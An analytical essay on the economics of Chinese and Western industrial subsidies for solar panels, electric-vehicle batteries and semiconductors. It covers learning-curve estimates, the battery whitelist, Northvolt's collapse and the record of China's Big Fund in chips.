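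Trade barriers have made Chinese solar exports harder for years. Chinese firms responded to the first American tariffs by moving some production to Malaysia, Thailand and Taiwan, and the United States then extended the tariffs to more countries. Because of forced labour in Xinjiang, it also blocks goods with components from the region, where China makes about half of its polysilicon.

The Chinese government is campaigning against *neijuan*, or "involution", its term for price competition that leaves every producer worse off. New standards on energy use and cost accounting are meant to curb sales below cost, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). From January 2027, mandatory limits on energy use and minimum efficiency grades should force some older plants to close. Closing them is difficult because many provide the jobs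 and tax revenue for which local governments supported them.

There are early signs of improvement. The manufacturer Jinko cut its loss from 1.73 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 to 290 million in the third, although Trina went from a small profit to a loss of 1.67 billion. The campaign may have helped, but Chinese installations in the third quarter were also 38 per cent higher than a year earlier.

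Only some of the lost money is waste. When a Chinese firm sells a panel below cost, the buyer gains what the firm loses, though many of those buyers live abroad. The waste is in idle factories and products that nobody needed. Nahm adds that very cheap silicon panels do a less visible harm by making it hard for newer and potentially better technologies to enter the market. Overcapacity has not stopped Chinese research, however. According to a summary by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, China now sets almost half of the world records for solar cell efficiency, up from none before 2005.

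### Solyndra and the American loans

Governments in OECD countries have also spent heavily on solar, and in 2023 and 2024 they spent more than China relative to sales. Their earlier efforts produced some well-known failures. Germany's Q-Cells, the world's largest solar cell maker in 2008, filed for insolvency in 2012, even though the feed-in tariff had created many customers at home.

Solyndra, a California start-up, received a $535 million federal loan guarantee in 2009 to make cylindrical panels that needed no polysilicon. The design made sense while polysilicon was scarce and expensive. Then new factories, many of them Chinese, brought its price down, and conventional panels became much cheaper. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, and the government lost most of the $528 million it had lent.

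The wider loan programme did much better. Tesla borrowed $465 million and repaid it in 2013, nine years early. The programme also financed the first five American solar-panel power plants larger than 100 megawatts, and private lenders funded many of the plants that followed. By late 2014 the Department of Energy had collected $810 million in interest, slightly more than its losses of about $780 million.

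That was not a profit, because the government had to borrow the money it lent. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated the programme's lifetime cost at $2.2 billion, after allowing for borrowing costs and expected defaults. That included $807 million for loans that had already defaulted. Solyndra was an expensive mistake, but the programme as a whole cost taxpayers a modest amount.

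### Why solar forgave so many mistakes

Chinese cities made many bad bets too, but most were on the same product. Crystalline silicon panels made up 95 per cent of world sales in 2021, and buyers could easily switch between manufacturers. A city that backed the wrong firm had usually still backed the right technology. When the firm failed, a rival could take over its factory, workers and customers.

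Because so many firms entered, the industry also did not depend on any one of them. Suntech was one of the largest Chinese manufacturers when it collapsed, but China's output kept growing. Banks and city governments lost money when firms failed, but officials did not need to predict which firms would survive.

A newcomer also did not need to match the best panels. In full sun, a panel that converts 20 per cent of the light into electricity needs five square metres to produce a kilowatt, while one that converts 16 per cent needs 6.25. The less efficient panels take more space, glass and mounting, but a low enough price makes up for that, especially where land is cheap. A firm with less efficient panels could therefore earn revenue and gain experience while it caught up.

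Finally, Chinese firms could buy equipment from toolmakers in Germany, Italy and the United States, who competed for their orders. A city could help a new firm buy a working production line before China could build one itself. No supplier had a monopoly like ASML's in EUV lithography, so a refusal by one company or government would probably have delayed the industry without stopping it.

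## Why did electric-vehicle and battery subsidies work in China?

Chinese makers of electric vehicles (EVs) grew mainly by selling at home, where their own government subsidised buyers, whereas Chinese solar manufacturers grew by selling to subsidised customers in Europe. In 2020 about 5 per cent of new cars sold in China were electric (including plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine). By 2025 the share was more than half, according to *The Demise of the Global ICE Industry* (Lewin, Kenney and colleagues, 2025), a history of the shift away from the internal combustion engine. Six Chinese companies made 67 per cent of the world's EV batteries in 2024, and the largest, CATL, made 38 per cent. By mid-2026 Chinese carmakers held 61 per cent of the world market for electric and other "new-energy" vehicles, according to *Price wars and survival*, an article in CKGSB Knowledge, which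 is published by a Beijing business school.

### The policies

From 2010 to 2022 the central government paid a rebate on each qualifying vehicle, with more for cars with a longer range. While cutting the payments, it raised the minimum range in stages, from 80 kilometres in 2013 to 300 in 2020, so carmakers had to keep improving their cars to stay eligible. Buyers were also exempt from the 10 per cent sales tax.

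Large cities encouraged electric-car sales through licence plates, which they ration to limit traffic. In Shanghai, a plate for a petrol car cost about 90,000 yuan at auction, while electric-car buyers got one free. The free plate was often worth more than the national rebate, and it cost the central government nothing. Drivers and charging companies were each waiting for the other to invest, and public money for charging stations eased this problem.

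From 2019, China also required carmakers to earn credits by making electric cars or buy credits from companies with a surplus. In the first year, a company that made a million petrol cars needed 100,000 credits, which it could earn by making 20,000 long-range electric cars at five credits each. Petrol-car companies that bought credits helped pay for the growth of their electric rivals.

The battery whitelist was a local-content rule. Between January 2016 and June 2019, a car qualified for the rebate only if its battery came from an approved supplier, and every approved supplier was Chinese. The share of China's EV models that used Chinese batteries rose from below 70 per cent to nearly 90 per cent.

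For car assembly, the government did the opposite and let Tesla build a wholly owned factory in Shanghai, although foreign carmakers had previously needed a Chinese partner. Tesla finished the plant in about ten months, and it became the company's largest. Chinese carmakers now had to compete at home with the world's leading EV company, and local suppliers gained a demanding customer.

Much of the success came from private companies that the state had not originally favoured. CSIS's *Industrial Policy Without Illusions* describes how BYD, Geely and Great Wall entered the car industry despite regulatory barriers and adapted faster than the state-owned carmakers, whose joint ventures had left China dependent on foreign petrol-engine technology. Later entrants such as Xiaomi and XPeng brought experience from electronics and software. Electric motors helped all these newcomers because they no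 longer had to match a century of engine development.

### What the support cost

In CSIS's *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), Scott Kennedy estimates that government support came to $230.9 billion between 2009 and 2023. This includes buyer rebates, the sales-tax exemption, charging infrastructure, research programmes and government purchases of EVs. Support averaged $6.7 billion a year until 2017 and was about $45 billion in both 2022 and 2023. Support per vehicle fell from $13,860 in 2018 to just under $4,800 in 2023.

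The total could be too high or too low. CSIS calculated the tax exemption from assumed average vehicle prices and got $39.6 billion for 2023, but the Chinese tax office reported only $17.2 billion. Using the tax office's figures for 2022 and 2023, the only years it has published, would reduce the 15-year total to about $191 billion.

CSIS's subsidy estimate leaves out local rebates, cheap land, cheap loans and investments by local governments. In 2020, for example, the city of Hefei put 5 billion yuan into the carmaker NIO for a 17 per cent stake in its main business. It also leaves out subsidies to suppliers. CATL alone received $809 million in 2023, up from $77 million in 2018.

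Most of the money CSIS counted went through buyers, so a carmaker benefited only if it sold cars. This tested companies better than factory-building grants do, though rebates could also keep a weak product on the market.

### How learning multiplied the subsidies

Battery prices fell by about 90 per cent in a decade. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, try to measure how much of this came from experience in making batteries and how much the subsidies contributed. They used data on EV sales from 2013 to 2020 in 13 countries, which together bought about 95 per cent of the world's EVs. The data include each model's battery supplier and the subsidy its buyers received.

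Battery costs are commercial secrets, so the team worked backwards from the price of each car:

car price = battery cost + other production costs + battery maker's markup + carmaker's markup

They first estimated how buyers respond to prices. For a typical model, a 1 per cent price increase reduced sales by about 3.5 per cent, which indicates how far a carmaker can raise its price above cost before losing too many customers. They then estimated the battery maker's markup by modelling how carmakers and suppliers bargain over battery prices. Subtracting this markup from the price left the production cost, and they compared changes in that cost with each supplier's cumulative output. They controlled separately for general technical progress, battery chemistry, material prices, factory size and carmakers' own experience.

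A supplier may sell more because it is already efficient, which would make learning look stronger than it is. To avoid this, the team used only the part of each supplier's output that they could predict from outside influences, especially subsidies and the whitelist. For example, if Norway increases its EV subsidy, the battery makers that supply cars sold there will make more batteries even if their factories are no better than their rivals'.

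The current version of the study puts the learning rate at 9.2 per cent. A January 2025 draft put it at 7.5 per cent. A November 2024 draft put it at 8.6 per cent, according to a seminar notice, EPIC's *Hyuk-soo Kwon, University of Chicago* (2024).

A learning rate of 9.2 per cent means that each doubling of output multiplies unit cost by 0.908, so b in the learning-curve formula is about 0.14. After ten doublings, output is 1,024 times higher and a battery that cost $1,000 costs about $380 (0.908^10 ≈ 0.38), a fall of 62 per cent. At this rate, a 90 per cent fall would take almost 24 doublings, or about 15 million times the original output. Learning within each company is therefore too weak to explain the whole fall in battery prices.

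Simpler estimates give a higher rate because they attribute the whole fall in costs to experience. Full Stack Economics' *Why battery costs have plunged 89 percent since 2010* cites a rate of about 18 per cent per doubling of output and reports that world output grew roughly 600-fold between 2010 and 2021, or a little over nine doublings. At that rate, costs would fall by about 84 per cent, close to the 89 per cent that the article reports. In the January draft by Barwick and colleagues, the rate fell from 13 per cent to 7.5 per cent after they controlled for technical progress and other influences.

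The current version attributes 42 per cent of the cost decline to learning and 34 per cent to industry-wide technical progress, according to SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*. This split is less certain than the total decline because output and technology advanced together. Some of the technical progress may also have come from companies that invested in research because subsidies had enlarged their market. If so, subsidies reduced costs by more than the learning rate suggests.

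Even modest learning by battery makers greatly increased the effect of subsidies on sales. A rebate sells more cars, which gives the battery maker experience and lowers its costs, and cheaper batteries sell still more cars. The study simulated the 13 countries' markets with subsidies and learning switched on or off. The table compares each case with the one that had neither.

| Simulation, 2013–2020 | Additional EV sales | Increase |
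|---|---|---|
| Subsidies without learning | 0.83 million | 28% |
| Learning without subsidies | 2.83 million | 95% |
| Subsidies and learning | 6.06 million | 204% |

With learning, subsidies raise the number of extra sales from 2.83 million to 6.06 million. That increase of 3.23 million is almost four times the 0.83 million sales that subsidies add without learning. A study that measured only the immediate response to a rebate would miss most of this effect.

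### Who gained

China's purchase subsidies in the study cost $22.3 billion and produced $32.3 billion in benefits to buyers and companies worldwide, after subtracting their cost. Nearly 93 per cent of the net benefit stayed in China, because Chinese buyers mostly chose domestic cars, most of which had domestic batteries. Europe kept only 26 per cent of the gains from its subsidies.

These figures cover only part of China's programme, and they do not show that the $230.9 billion was worth spending. The study doesn't fully model petrol cars, so its calculation leaves out the sales that petrol-car companies lose when buyers switch to electric cars. The main results also exclude the benefits of lower pollution.

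The usual economic case for subsidising an industry that improves with experience is that companies also learn from their rivals' production. Barwick and colleagues found little sign of this among battery makers in the same country. A company learned only about 4 per cent as much from a unit of a rival's output as from a unit of its own, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Irwin and Klenow's estimate for memory chips was about a third.

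The team found a different justification for subsidies in the supply chain. When CATL learns to make batteries more cheaply, carmakers can earn more and drivers can pay less. In the model, CATL keeps only 22 per cent of the total benefit from its learning, so it has too little reason to expand early at a loss. A rebate for car buyers can correct this even if no rival copies CATL.

### Why the whitelist came at the right time

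By the study's estimates, the leading Chinese battery makers had costs of about $750 per kilowatt-hour of capacity in 2014, compared with $650 for South Korean companies and $550 for Japanese ones. These figures reflect only differences in experience. The Chinese companies caught up with the Koreans by 2018 and the Japanese by 2020.

The whitelist accelerated this, raising Chinese battery makers' sales by 24 per cent between 2016 and 2020 and cutting foreign suppliers' sales by 14 per cent. According to the January draft, Chinese battery makers gained $3.2 billion in profit, while Chinese buyers lost $0.8 billion because they paid more for cars. Chinese carmakers lost money at first, since some had to give up cheaper foreign batteries, but gained from 2018 as domestic batteries improved.

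China gained overall, but the January draft put other countries' loss at $5.9 billion, more than Chinese battery makers gained. SCCEI reports a foreign loss of $7.6 billion from the revised version. Part of the loss fell on American and European carmakers, whose Japanese and Korean suppliers learned more slowly after losing Chinese orders.

The team then simulated the same rule as if it had applied five years later, from 2021 to 2024. Chinese battery makers still gained, but only about a tenth as much. Buyers and carmakers lost more, and China as a whole became worse off.

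The delay matters because battery makers' costs fall as they produce more. Suppose costs fall by 9.2 per cent each time a company's cumulative production doubles (its learning rate). If a newcomer has made one gigawatt-hour of batteries and the leader has made eight, the leader is three doublings ahead and the newcomer's costs are about a third higher. The newcomer needs orders for another seven gigawatt-hours to reach the leader's present level. If the leader has already made 128 gigawatt-hours, the newcomer's costs are nearly twice as high and it needs orders for another 127. Until it catches up, its customers must pay for worse or more expensive batteries.

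By 2021, the same percentage reduction in battery costs also saved less money. Batteries had cost $600 to $800 per kilowatt-hour in 2014, but less than $200 by 2021. A 9.2 per cent reduction saves $64 on a cost of $700 but only $18 on $200.

The exact result depends on a simulation that holds market structure and subsidies as they were in 2020, although both later changed. The simulation also gives no value to a secure domestic supply, for which a government might accept a loss. The basic trade-off does not depend on those details. *Industrial Policies for Multi-Stage Production* (Head, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in North America, local-content rules quadruple the growth in battery-cell factories that buyer subsidies bring about. But the rules also raise costs and discourage some companies from using the subsidies, which undoes more than half of the increase in EV adoption.

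China was also lucky in its timing. Mazzocco (2023) told a US congressional commission that China's policies coincided with improving batteries and growing acceptance of EVs, while many established carmakers dismissed the technology until recently. A government that copied the whitelist today would face experienced Chinese suppliers with very low prices.

### Northvolt's late start

Two former Tesla executives founded Northvolt in Sweden in 2016 to give Europe its own battery maker. They planned to build 150 gigawatt-hours of annual capacity by 2030, enough for about 2.5 million cars with 60-kilowatt-hour batteries. Investors, banks and governments committed roughly $15 billion, although Northvolt never drew all of it. Germany's state development bank put in about €600 million.

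Northvolt's first factory, in the northern Swedish town of Skellefteå, was supposed to make 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year. In 2023 it produced less than 1 per cent of that. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in 2024 after delays, and Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025.

Northvolt's immediate problem was that it could not make enough good cells. Small impurities can ruin a battery, and engineers must adjust hundreds of settings, often by experience. Even Tesla and Panasonic initially scrapped 80 to 90 per cent of their Nevada factory's output and took years to cut this to 15 per cent. Northvolt had no comparable experience. It also tried to produce its own battery materials and planned factories in Germany and Canada before its first plant worked properly.

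Northvolt was also learning while its competitors' prices fell. Lewin and colleagues cite a drop from $180 per kilowatt-hour in 2022 to $115 in 2024. Slower growth in European EV sales made it even harder to find customers who would wait.

European governments spent $16.4 billion on subsidies for EV buyers between 2013 and 2020, but most of the cars contained Japanese or Korean batteries. The subsidies therefore gave those suppliers the production experience that a European company would later need. Batteries could be made in Europe, since the Korean company LG already ran a large plant in Poland, but Northvolt lacked LG's experience.

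Other newcomers have had similar trouble. *The Learning Curve You Cannot Buy*, an article in the industry newsletter vsquareddeepbrief, counts 14 Western battery companies that collapsed between January 2025 and April 2026 after raising over $20 billion. It attributes the collapses to a belief that money could replace time in manufacturing. These failures suggest that a late entrant needs enough money and patient customers to get through several years of poor output. They don't prove that late subsidies must fail, because bad management and weak demand also contributed.

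### Fraud and the price war

China's subsidies wasted money too. In 2016 the finance ministry inspected about 90 manufacturers and named five bus makers that had improperly claimed about 1 billion yuan (roughly $150 million). One of them, Gemsea, had invented sales, while others had claimed rebates for unfinished vehicles. These claims were a small part of the support that CSIS counted for those years, though inspectors may have missed some. The government then required fleet buyers to drive a vehicle 30,000 kilometres before its manufacturer could collect the rebate.

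Too many companies also entered. CSIS counted about 200 EV producers in 2024 and found that very few EV or battery makers were profitable. By a lower count, 96 companies had a record of making EVs at the end of 2023, and only 41 of those could make more than 10,000 a year. WM Motor, once among the best-funded start-ups, filed for bankruptcy in October 2023. Battery makers overbuilt as well, and in 2023 they used less than 40 per cent of their maximum cell capacity.

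The survivors have cut prices repeatedly. Profit in China's car industry fell from 7.8 per cent of revenue in 2017 to 4.1 per cent in 2025, according to 金融界's *崔东树解读汽车行业盈利* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese financial news site. Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China’s Auto Industry* reports a margin of 1.4 per cent in September 2026, the lowest for any month on record. The margin recovered only to 1.9 per cent in October. Over the first ten months of the year, profit fell 26 per cent to 286.7 billion yuan, or 3.2 per cent of revenue, according to 央广网's *乘联分会：前10月汽车行业利润率3.2%* (2026), a report from China's national radio broadcaster.

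Cui Dongshu, the head of China's passenger-car association, calls the price war the root cause, but his figures suggest that rising costs played a part too. In the first three quarters, revenue per vehicle rose by 5.8 per cent, while costs rose by 7 per cent as metals and semiconductors became more expensive. Cautious buyers and a weak market for petrol cars also contributed.

The figures also cover petrol cars and parts, so they do not show how much EV makers earned. The car industry as a whole is still profitable, unlike China's main solar manufacturers. But a 3.2 per cent margin leaves little money for the next generation of cars, and weaker companies may survive only if local governments keep supporting them.

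## What has China's chip money bought?

China's electric-car subsidies mostly reached companies through their customers, but in chips the state has more often funded producers directly by buying their shares. It has done this mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which has raised about 687 billion yuan ($96 billion) in three phases since 2014. Some of the companies it backed now earn large profits, but China missed both of its official targets for making its own chips.

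### How the Big Fund works

The Ministry of Finance holds the biggest stake in the fund's current phase, alongside state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments (Lim 2024, *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development*). The fund buys minority stakes in chip companies and sells them some years later. For example, it owned 22.86 per cent of Shanghai Siltronic, a maker of silicon wafers, when the company went public in 2020. It still had 15.49 per cent in early 2026, when it announced it would sell up to three percentage points more.

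The fund subsidizes a company only when it pays more than private investors would, waits longer for a return or accepts a risk they refuse. The 687 billion yuan is therefore a poor measure of how much support the companies received. The fund could make a profit overall and still have created companies that would not otherwise exist.

Local governments add their own money. *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* (Tiffert) cites an estimate of $73 billion in national and local chip funds, and in 2021 Shanghai set aside $50 billion in financing for a single chip cluster. Cities compete for the industry. *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (Ho, 2025) describes local officials who want a complete local supply chain, including segments where another Chinese city is already stronger.

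| Phase | Raised (yuan) | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| I (2014) | 138.7 billion | Chip factories, as well as packaging, equipment and design software |
| II (2019) | 204.1 billion | Factories again, including memory, with more attention to suppliers |
| III (2024) | 344 billion | Equipment, materials, advanced packaging and AI chips |

The fund changed targets after American export restrictions exposed how much Chinese factories relied on foreign tools. Its largest phase II investment was about 10.7 billion yuan in the chip manufacturer SMIC, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). A leading phase III deal put only 450 million yuan into a company that makes tools for stacking memory chips. But in November 2026, DIGITIMES reported on its page *China's Big Fund* that phase III was turning to large-scale manufacturing on 12-inch wafers and to acquisitions of equipment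 companies.

The fund's earlier phases have started to sell their stakes. Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) describes the sales as part of the fund's normal exit cycle. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* interprets them as a signal that a decade of subsidies is ending and companies must support themselves. The sales it lists are too small to justify that interpretation. The fund cut its stake in the chip designer Telink from 6.93 to 5.97 per cent, and in another designer, Centec, from 14.6 to 14 per cent.

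In June 2026 the Big Fund also became SMIC's third-largest shareholder. SMIC issued shares worth 40.6 billion yuan to the fund and four other investors in exchange for their 49 per cent stake in a Beijing subsidiary, as Cao (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post. The fund put in no new cash, but it now directly owns more of the company at the centre of Chinese chip manufacturing.

### The missed targets

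The 2015 plan *Made in China 2025* set targets of 40 per cent self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. How far short China fell depends on what counts as a Chinese chip. The count could include chips that foreign companies make in China, such as Samsung's memory chips from Xi'an, or chips that Chinese companies design but have made abroad, such as phone processors made by TSMC in Taiwan.

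According to EMSNow's *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its "Made in China 2025" Goals*, the market-research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, made $22.7 billion worth of chips in 2020, or 15.9 per cent of what the country bought. Chinese-owned companies made only $8.3 billion of that, a self-sufficiency rate of 5.9 per cent. TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025) forecast that production in China, again including foreign-owned factories, would be $33.6 billion in 2025, or about 18 per cent of a $183 billion market.

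Other estimates are much higher. Chinese companies supplied 33 per cent of the market in 2024, according to a Nikkei report summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026). Igor's Lab, a German hardware site, reported that Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University, put the 2022 domestic share at 41.4 per cent, up from 13 per cent in 2013.

This gap probably exists because the higher estimates count chips that Chinese companies design but have made abroad. The estimates may also value chips differently, since a contract manufacturer's revenue is only its fee for making the chip, which is less than the designer charges for the finished product. Foreign-owned plants cannot explain the gap, because the 33 per cent figure excludes them and is still higher than the 18 per cent figure, which includes them.

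Measures of factory capacity vary just as widely. Igor's Lab reports Wei's figures of 440,000 wafers a month from domestic manufacturers against a need for 1.5 million, or 29 per cent. Yole Group's *Semiconductor Industry 2025* finds that contract factories in China could supply 112 per cent of the chips in electronics that Chinese customers buy. But China also assembles electronics for the rest of the world, and the same factories could supply only 71 per cent of the chips that go into those.

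None of the sales-based estimates is close to 70 per cent, and Wei himself called that target almost unattainable. *Semiconductors* (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025) describes chips as the only one of the plan's ten priority areas to miss its targets. That probably overstates how well the other nine did. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group for the US Chamber of Commerce, also found heavy dependence on foreign companies in commercial aircraft and high-end machine tools.

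Local governments made the chip target harder to reach by often favouring Intel, Samsung or TSMC over Chinese newcomers, because an established foreign company was a safer investment. Tom's Hardware's *Goals of 'Made in China 2025' Are Unachievable* cites Wei's figures showing that, from 2016, foreign-owned chip factories in China grew by 30 per cent a year and Chinese-owned ones by 14.7 per cent.

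### Factories that made nothing

In early 2018 the city of Wuhan broke ground on a chip factory for a new company, Wuhan Hongxin (HSMC). The company promised China's first 7-nanometre production line and a second line at 14 nanometres. It hired a former chief operating officer of TSMC as its head and more than 100 TSMC engineers. The planned investment was $18.5 billion, and the company had received more than $2 billion by the end of 2019. The project collapsed in 2020, before any building was finished.

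One of Hongxin's founders had only an elementary-school education and used a false identity, and another had sold herbal medicine and tobacco. Both disappeared. Tiffert counts at least five other major chip ventures that failed between 2019 and 2021, two of them after obtaining billions of yuan in state financing. In the first ten months of 2020, 58,000 businesses registered as chip companies, many of them from unrelated trades.

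Tsinghua Unigroup was a bigger failure, but it was a real business. Its head, a property developer with exceptional access to state credit, tried to enter the chip industry by buying companies. Over five years, he sought to invest $47 billion in Western companies, including $23 billion for the American memory maker Micron, a bid that US regulators blocked. Unigroup defaulted with about $30 billion in debt, entered bankruptcy in 2021 and emerged a year later under new owners. Some of the borrowing paid for working businesses and creditors recovered part of their money, so not all of the $30 billion was wasted.

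In 2022 the authorities arrested or began investigating several people who had directed the state's chip money. They included Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's former president, and Lu Jun, who had led Sino IC Capital, the company that manages the fund. Prosecutors charged Lu with bribery in March 2024. Both men were still awaiting trial in 2026, according to China Policy. The investors it cites expect the cases to make the fund's third phase more cautious.

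### The companies that grew

China's clearest gains are in mature chips, which are made with older methods and still used in cars, appliances and industrial machines. China had 25 per cent of the world's capacity for these chips in 2024, and the industry association SEMI expects its share to reach 42 per cent by 2028. SMIC, which the fund supported in both of its first two phases, had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It also surprised American officials in 2023 by making a more advanced chip, the 7-nanometre processor in a Huawei phone.

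YMTC, founded in Wuhan in 2016, makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. The Big Fund's first two phases together own about 23 per cent of it. YMTC has reportedly received $24 billion in subsidies, and its share of the world market rose from about 1 per cent in 2020 to 5 per cent in 2021. In 2022 it was the first company to sell flash chips with more than 200 layers of memory cells. The United States put it on a trade blacklist that December, but it has kept expanding. In 2025 it started a $2.9 billion project with money from its home province and none from the Big Fund.

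Chinese companies have also moved into chipmaking equipment. NAURA, the largest of them and a phase I investment, sells a broad range of tools and in 2025 bought into Kingsemi, another toolmaker. AMEC introduced machines for logic chips at 5 nanometres and below at a trade fair in March 2026, but this does not prove that factories can use them in volume. AMEC expects to need another five to ten years before it can supply more than 60 per cent of the high-performance equipment in its field.

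The most striking success is CXMT, a company founded in Hefei in 2016 that makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan, more than seven times the figure a year earlier, according to *长鑫科技前三季净利1320.4亿元* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The company made a net profit of 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of the year, after a loss of 5.3 billion in the same period of 2025.

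### Subsidy, shortage and export controls

CXMT could not have grown this quickly in an ordinary market. AI data centres need so much memory that demand far exceeds supply, and CXMT attributes its results mainly to this shortage in its filing, according to 每日经济新闻's *长鑫科技：2026年前三季度净利润1320.4亿元 同比扭亏为盈* (2026). The research firm Counterpoint estimates that the whole DRAM market grew by 369 per cent in a year, mostly through higher prices. CXMT's share rose from 5 to 9 per cent, according to the South Korean news report *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026).

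If CXMT had only grown as fast as the market, its quarterly revenue would have risen from 16.6 billion yuan to about 78 billion. Its actual revenue was about 41 billion higher because its market share grew, but boom prices inflated the value of that gain. In a market the size of the previous year's, the same gain in share would have added less than 9 billion yuan.

Other memory companies did well too. China's 12 listed memory chipmakers earned 117.2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with a loss of about half a billion yuan a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026). Companies other than CXMT earned about a third of that profit.

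CXMT had factories ready when the shortage came because Hefei's public investors had funded it for more than ten years, including during slumps when memory makers usually cut spending. They provided the most capital but left control to the managers, according to Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating company. Dagong doubts that other cities can simply copy this, because Hefei had sound finances, a skilled investment team, an existing electronics industry and rules that protected officials from blame for honest failures.

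The company also became better at making memory. Its chief executive attributed lower unit costs to fuller use of its three factories and fewer defective chips (Zhang 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Subsidies are meant to buy this kind of learning, though the boom also helped fill the factories.

Export controls cut Chinese factories off from the best foreign tools, and the 2022 blacklisting set YMTC back just as it was challenging larger rivals. But the controls also gave Chinese toolmakers customers. Tiffert notes that Chinese factories had been reluctant to use domestic machines while they could buy better foreign ones. The Big Fund had paid for NAURA's growth since phase I, but it could not overcome that reluctance. The controls removed much of the factories' choice, so subsidies do not account for all of the toolmakers' recent growth.

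### The fund on the five tests

The fund has done well on output and market share in mature chips and memory, even though China missed its national targets. It has done less well at the technical frontier. YMTC's flash memory is close to the best in the world, but SMIC's most advanced processors are well behind TSMC's. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that CXMT has tested samples of its sixth-generation DRAM, but that no Chinese company makes high-bandwidth memory in volume.

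CXMT is profitable enough to survive a large fall in prices. Its gross margin of 89.5 per cent in the third quarter implies production costs of about 12 billion yuan. If prices fell by three-quarters and those costs stayed the same, it would have about 17 billion yuan left for research, which cost 4.2 billion, and other expenses. If prices fell to a seventh of their current level, research would use up nearly all the money left after production costs. Memory prices are notoriously unstable, and the next slump will show whether CXMT can survive without support. Some companies in the fund's portfolio are unprofitable even now. Anlogic, one of the designers whose shares the fund is selling, expected to lose at least 230 million yuan in 2025.

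The fund itself may prove to be a very good investment. CXMT was worth 3.28 trillion yuan when its first day of trading ended in July 2026 (吴, 2026, *多重利好渐显 A股市场转机将至*). At midday it had been worth more than Intel (China Daily, 2026, *CXMT debuts as most valuable A-share stock, surpassing Intel in market value*). Phase II's reported stake of 8.73 per cent would have been worth between 257 and 286 billion yuan at the close, depending on whether that percentage allows for the new shares. Either value is more than the 204 billion yuan phase II raised for all its investments.

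This does not show that the chip drive as a whole was worth its cost. The fund could not sell such a large stake at the first-day price, and a memory slump would reduce the stake's value. The fund's accounts also leave out most of the losses. Wuhan, for example, paid for Hongxin. Goldberg and colleagues used uncertain estimates that put the provinces' chip commitments at several times the Big Fund's. But China gains when its electronics makers pay CXMT's high prices instead of sending the money to South Korea. The available figures are too incomplete to say whether the benefits exceed the costs.

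China's supply of memory and mature chips is more secure than it was, but its factories still need foreign equipment. When Tiffert wrote, China could make chips entirely with its own tools only at 90 nanometres and above, a technology about two decades old. Chinese toolmakers have advanced since then, but a 7-nanometre production line with only domestic equipment is still a goal for 2030. Until China has such a line, a foreign government can slow its advanced factories by withholding machines, parts and repairs.

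### Was the waste necessary?

Some analysts think China could not have built a whole supply chain without many failures. Duchâtel and colleagues call the duplication between cities "intentional inefficiency", in which the state pays for too many companies, lets them compete and then consolidates the survivors. Ho agrees that the competition produced strong companies but doubts that Beijing planned the excess, since central officials have repeatedly warned against it. Ho also says subsidies along the whole chain reinforced one another, because subsidised electronics makers bought more chips, which gave chip factories experience and a reason to expand.

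Boullenois and colleagues are much more critical. They describe "profound waste" from local projects that copied one another, and note that China's overall productivity growth stagnated while industrial policy expanded. Local governments now have to cut other spending to pay for it. But this criticism covers all of *Made in China 2025*, and slow productivity growth has many causes, so it cannot show that the chip money in particular was badly spent.

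Much of the disagreement comes from treating every loss as the same kind of waste. CXMT's years of losses paid for factories and for workers who learned to run them, and no government could have known in advance that the spending would succeed. Hongxin's losses produced no chips and hardly any experience, and a check on its founders' identities might have prevented them. China's government seems to have drawn a similar distinction. Its later programme for smaller technology companies, known as "little giants", screens applicants carefully and tracks their performance.

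The duplicated factories are harder to judge. If Beijing had funded only one memory company in 2016, it might have chosen Unigroup's, which had the better political connections. Competition between cities gave Hefei a chance to back CXMT instead. This argument justifies several serious attempts at each important product, but not tens of thousands of new chip companies in a single year.

### The goals for 2030

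China's new plans put less emphasis on a single self-sufficiency rate. In September 2026 the government published a five-year plan for electronics manufacturing that makes "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" its first task for strengthening the industry's foundations. The plan covers design software, equipment, materials, manufacturing and packaging, according to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). Its main numerical targets are for the whole electronics industry, which is meant to reach revenue above 30 trillion yuan by 2030 and spend 3.5 per cent of revenue on research.

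The widely quoted goal of 80 per cent self-sufficiency by 2030 comes from 13 industry executives. They also want stable production at 14 nanometres and a 7-nanometre line built entirely with Chinese equipment. To get to 80 per cent from the 33 per cent that Nikkei reported for 2024, China would have to gain almost eight percentage points a year. On Wei's more generous measure, it gained about three points a year between 2013 and 2022.

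High memory prices could make the goal look closer than it is. CXMT's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $17.8 billion, more than half the value TechInsights had forecast for all chip production in China in 2025. A self-sufficiency rate based on sales could therefore rise sharply in 2026 even if Chinese factories made few more chips.

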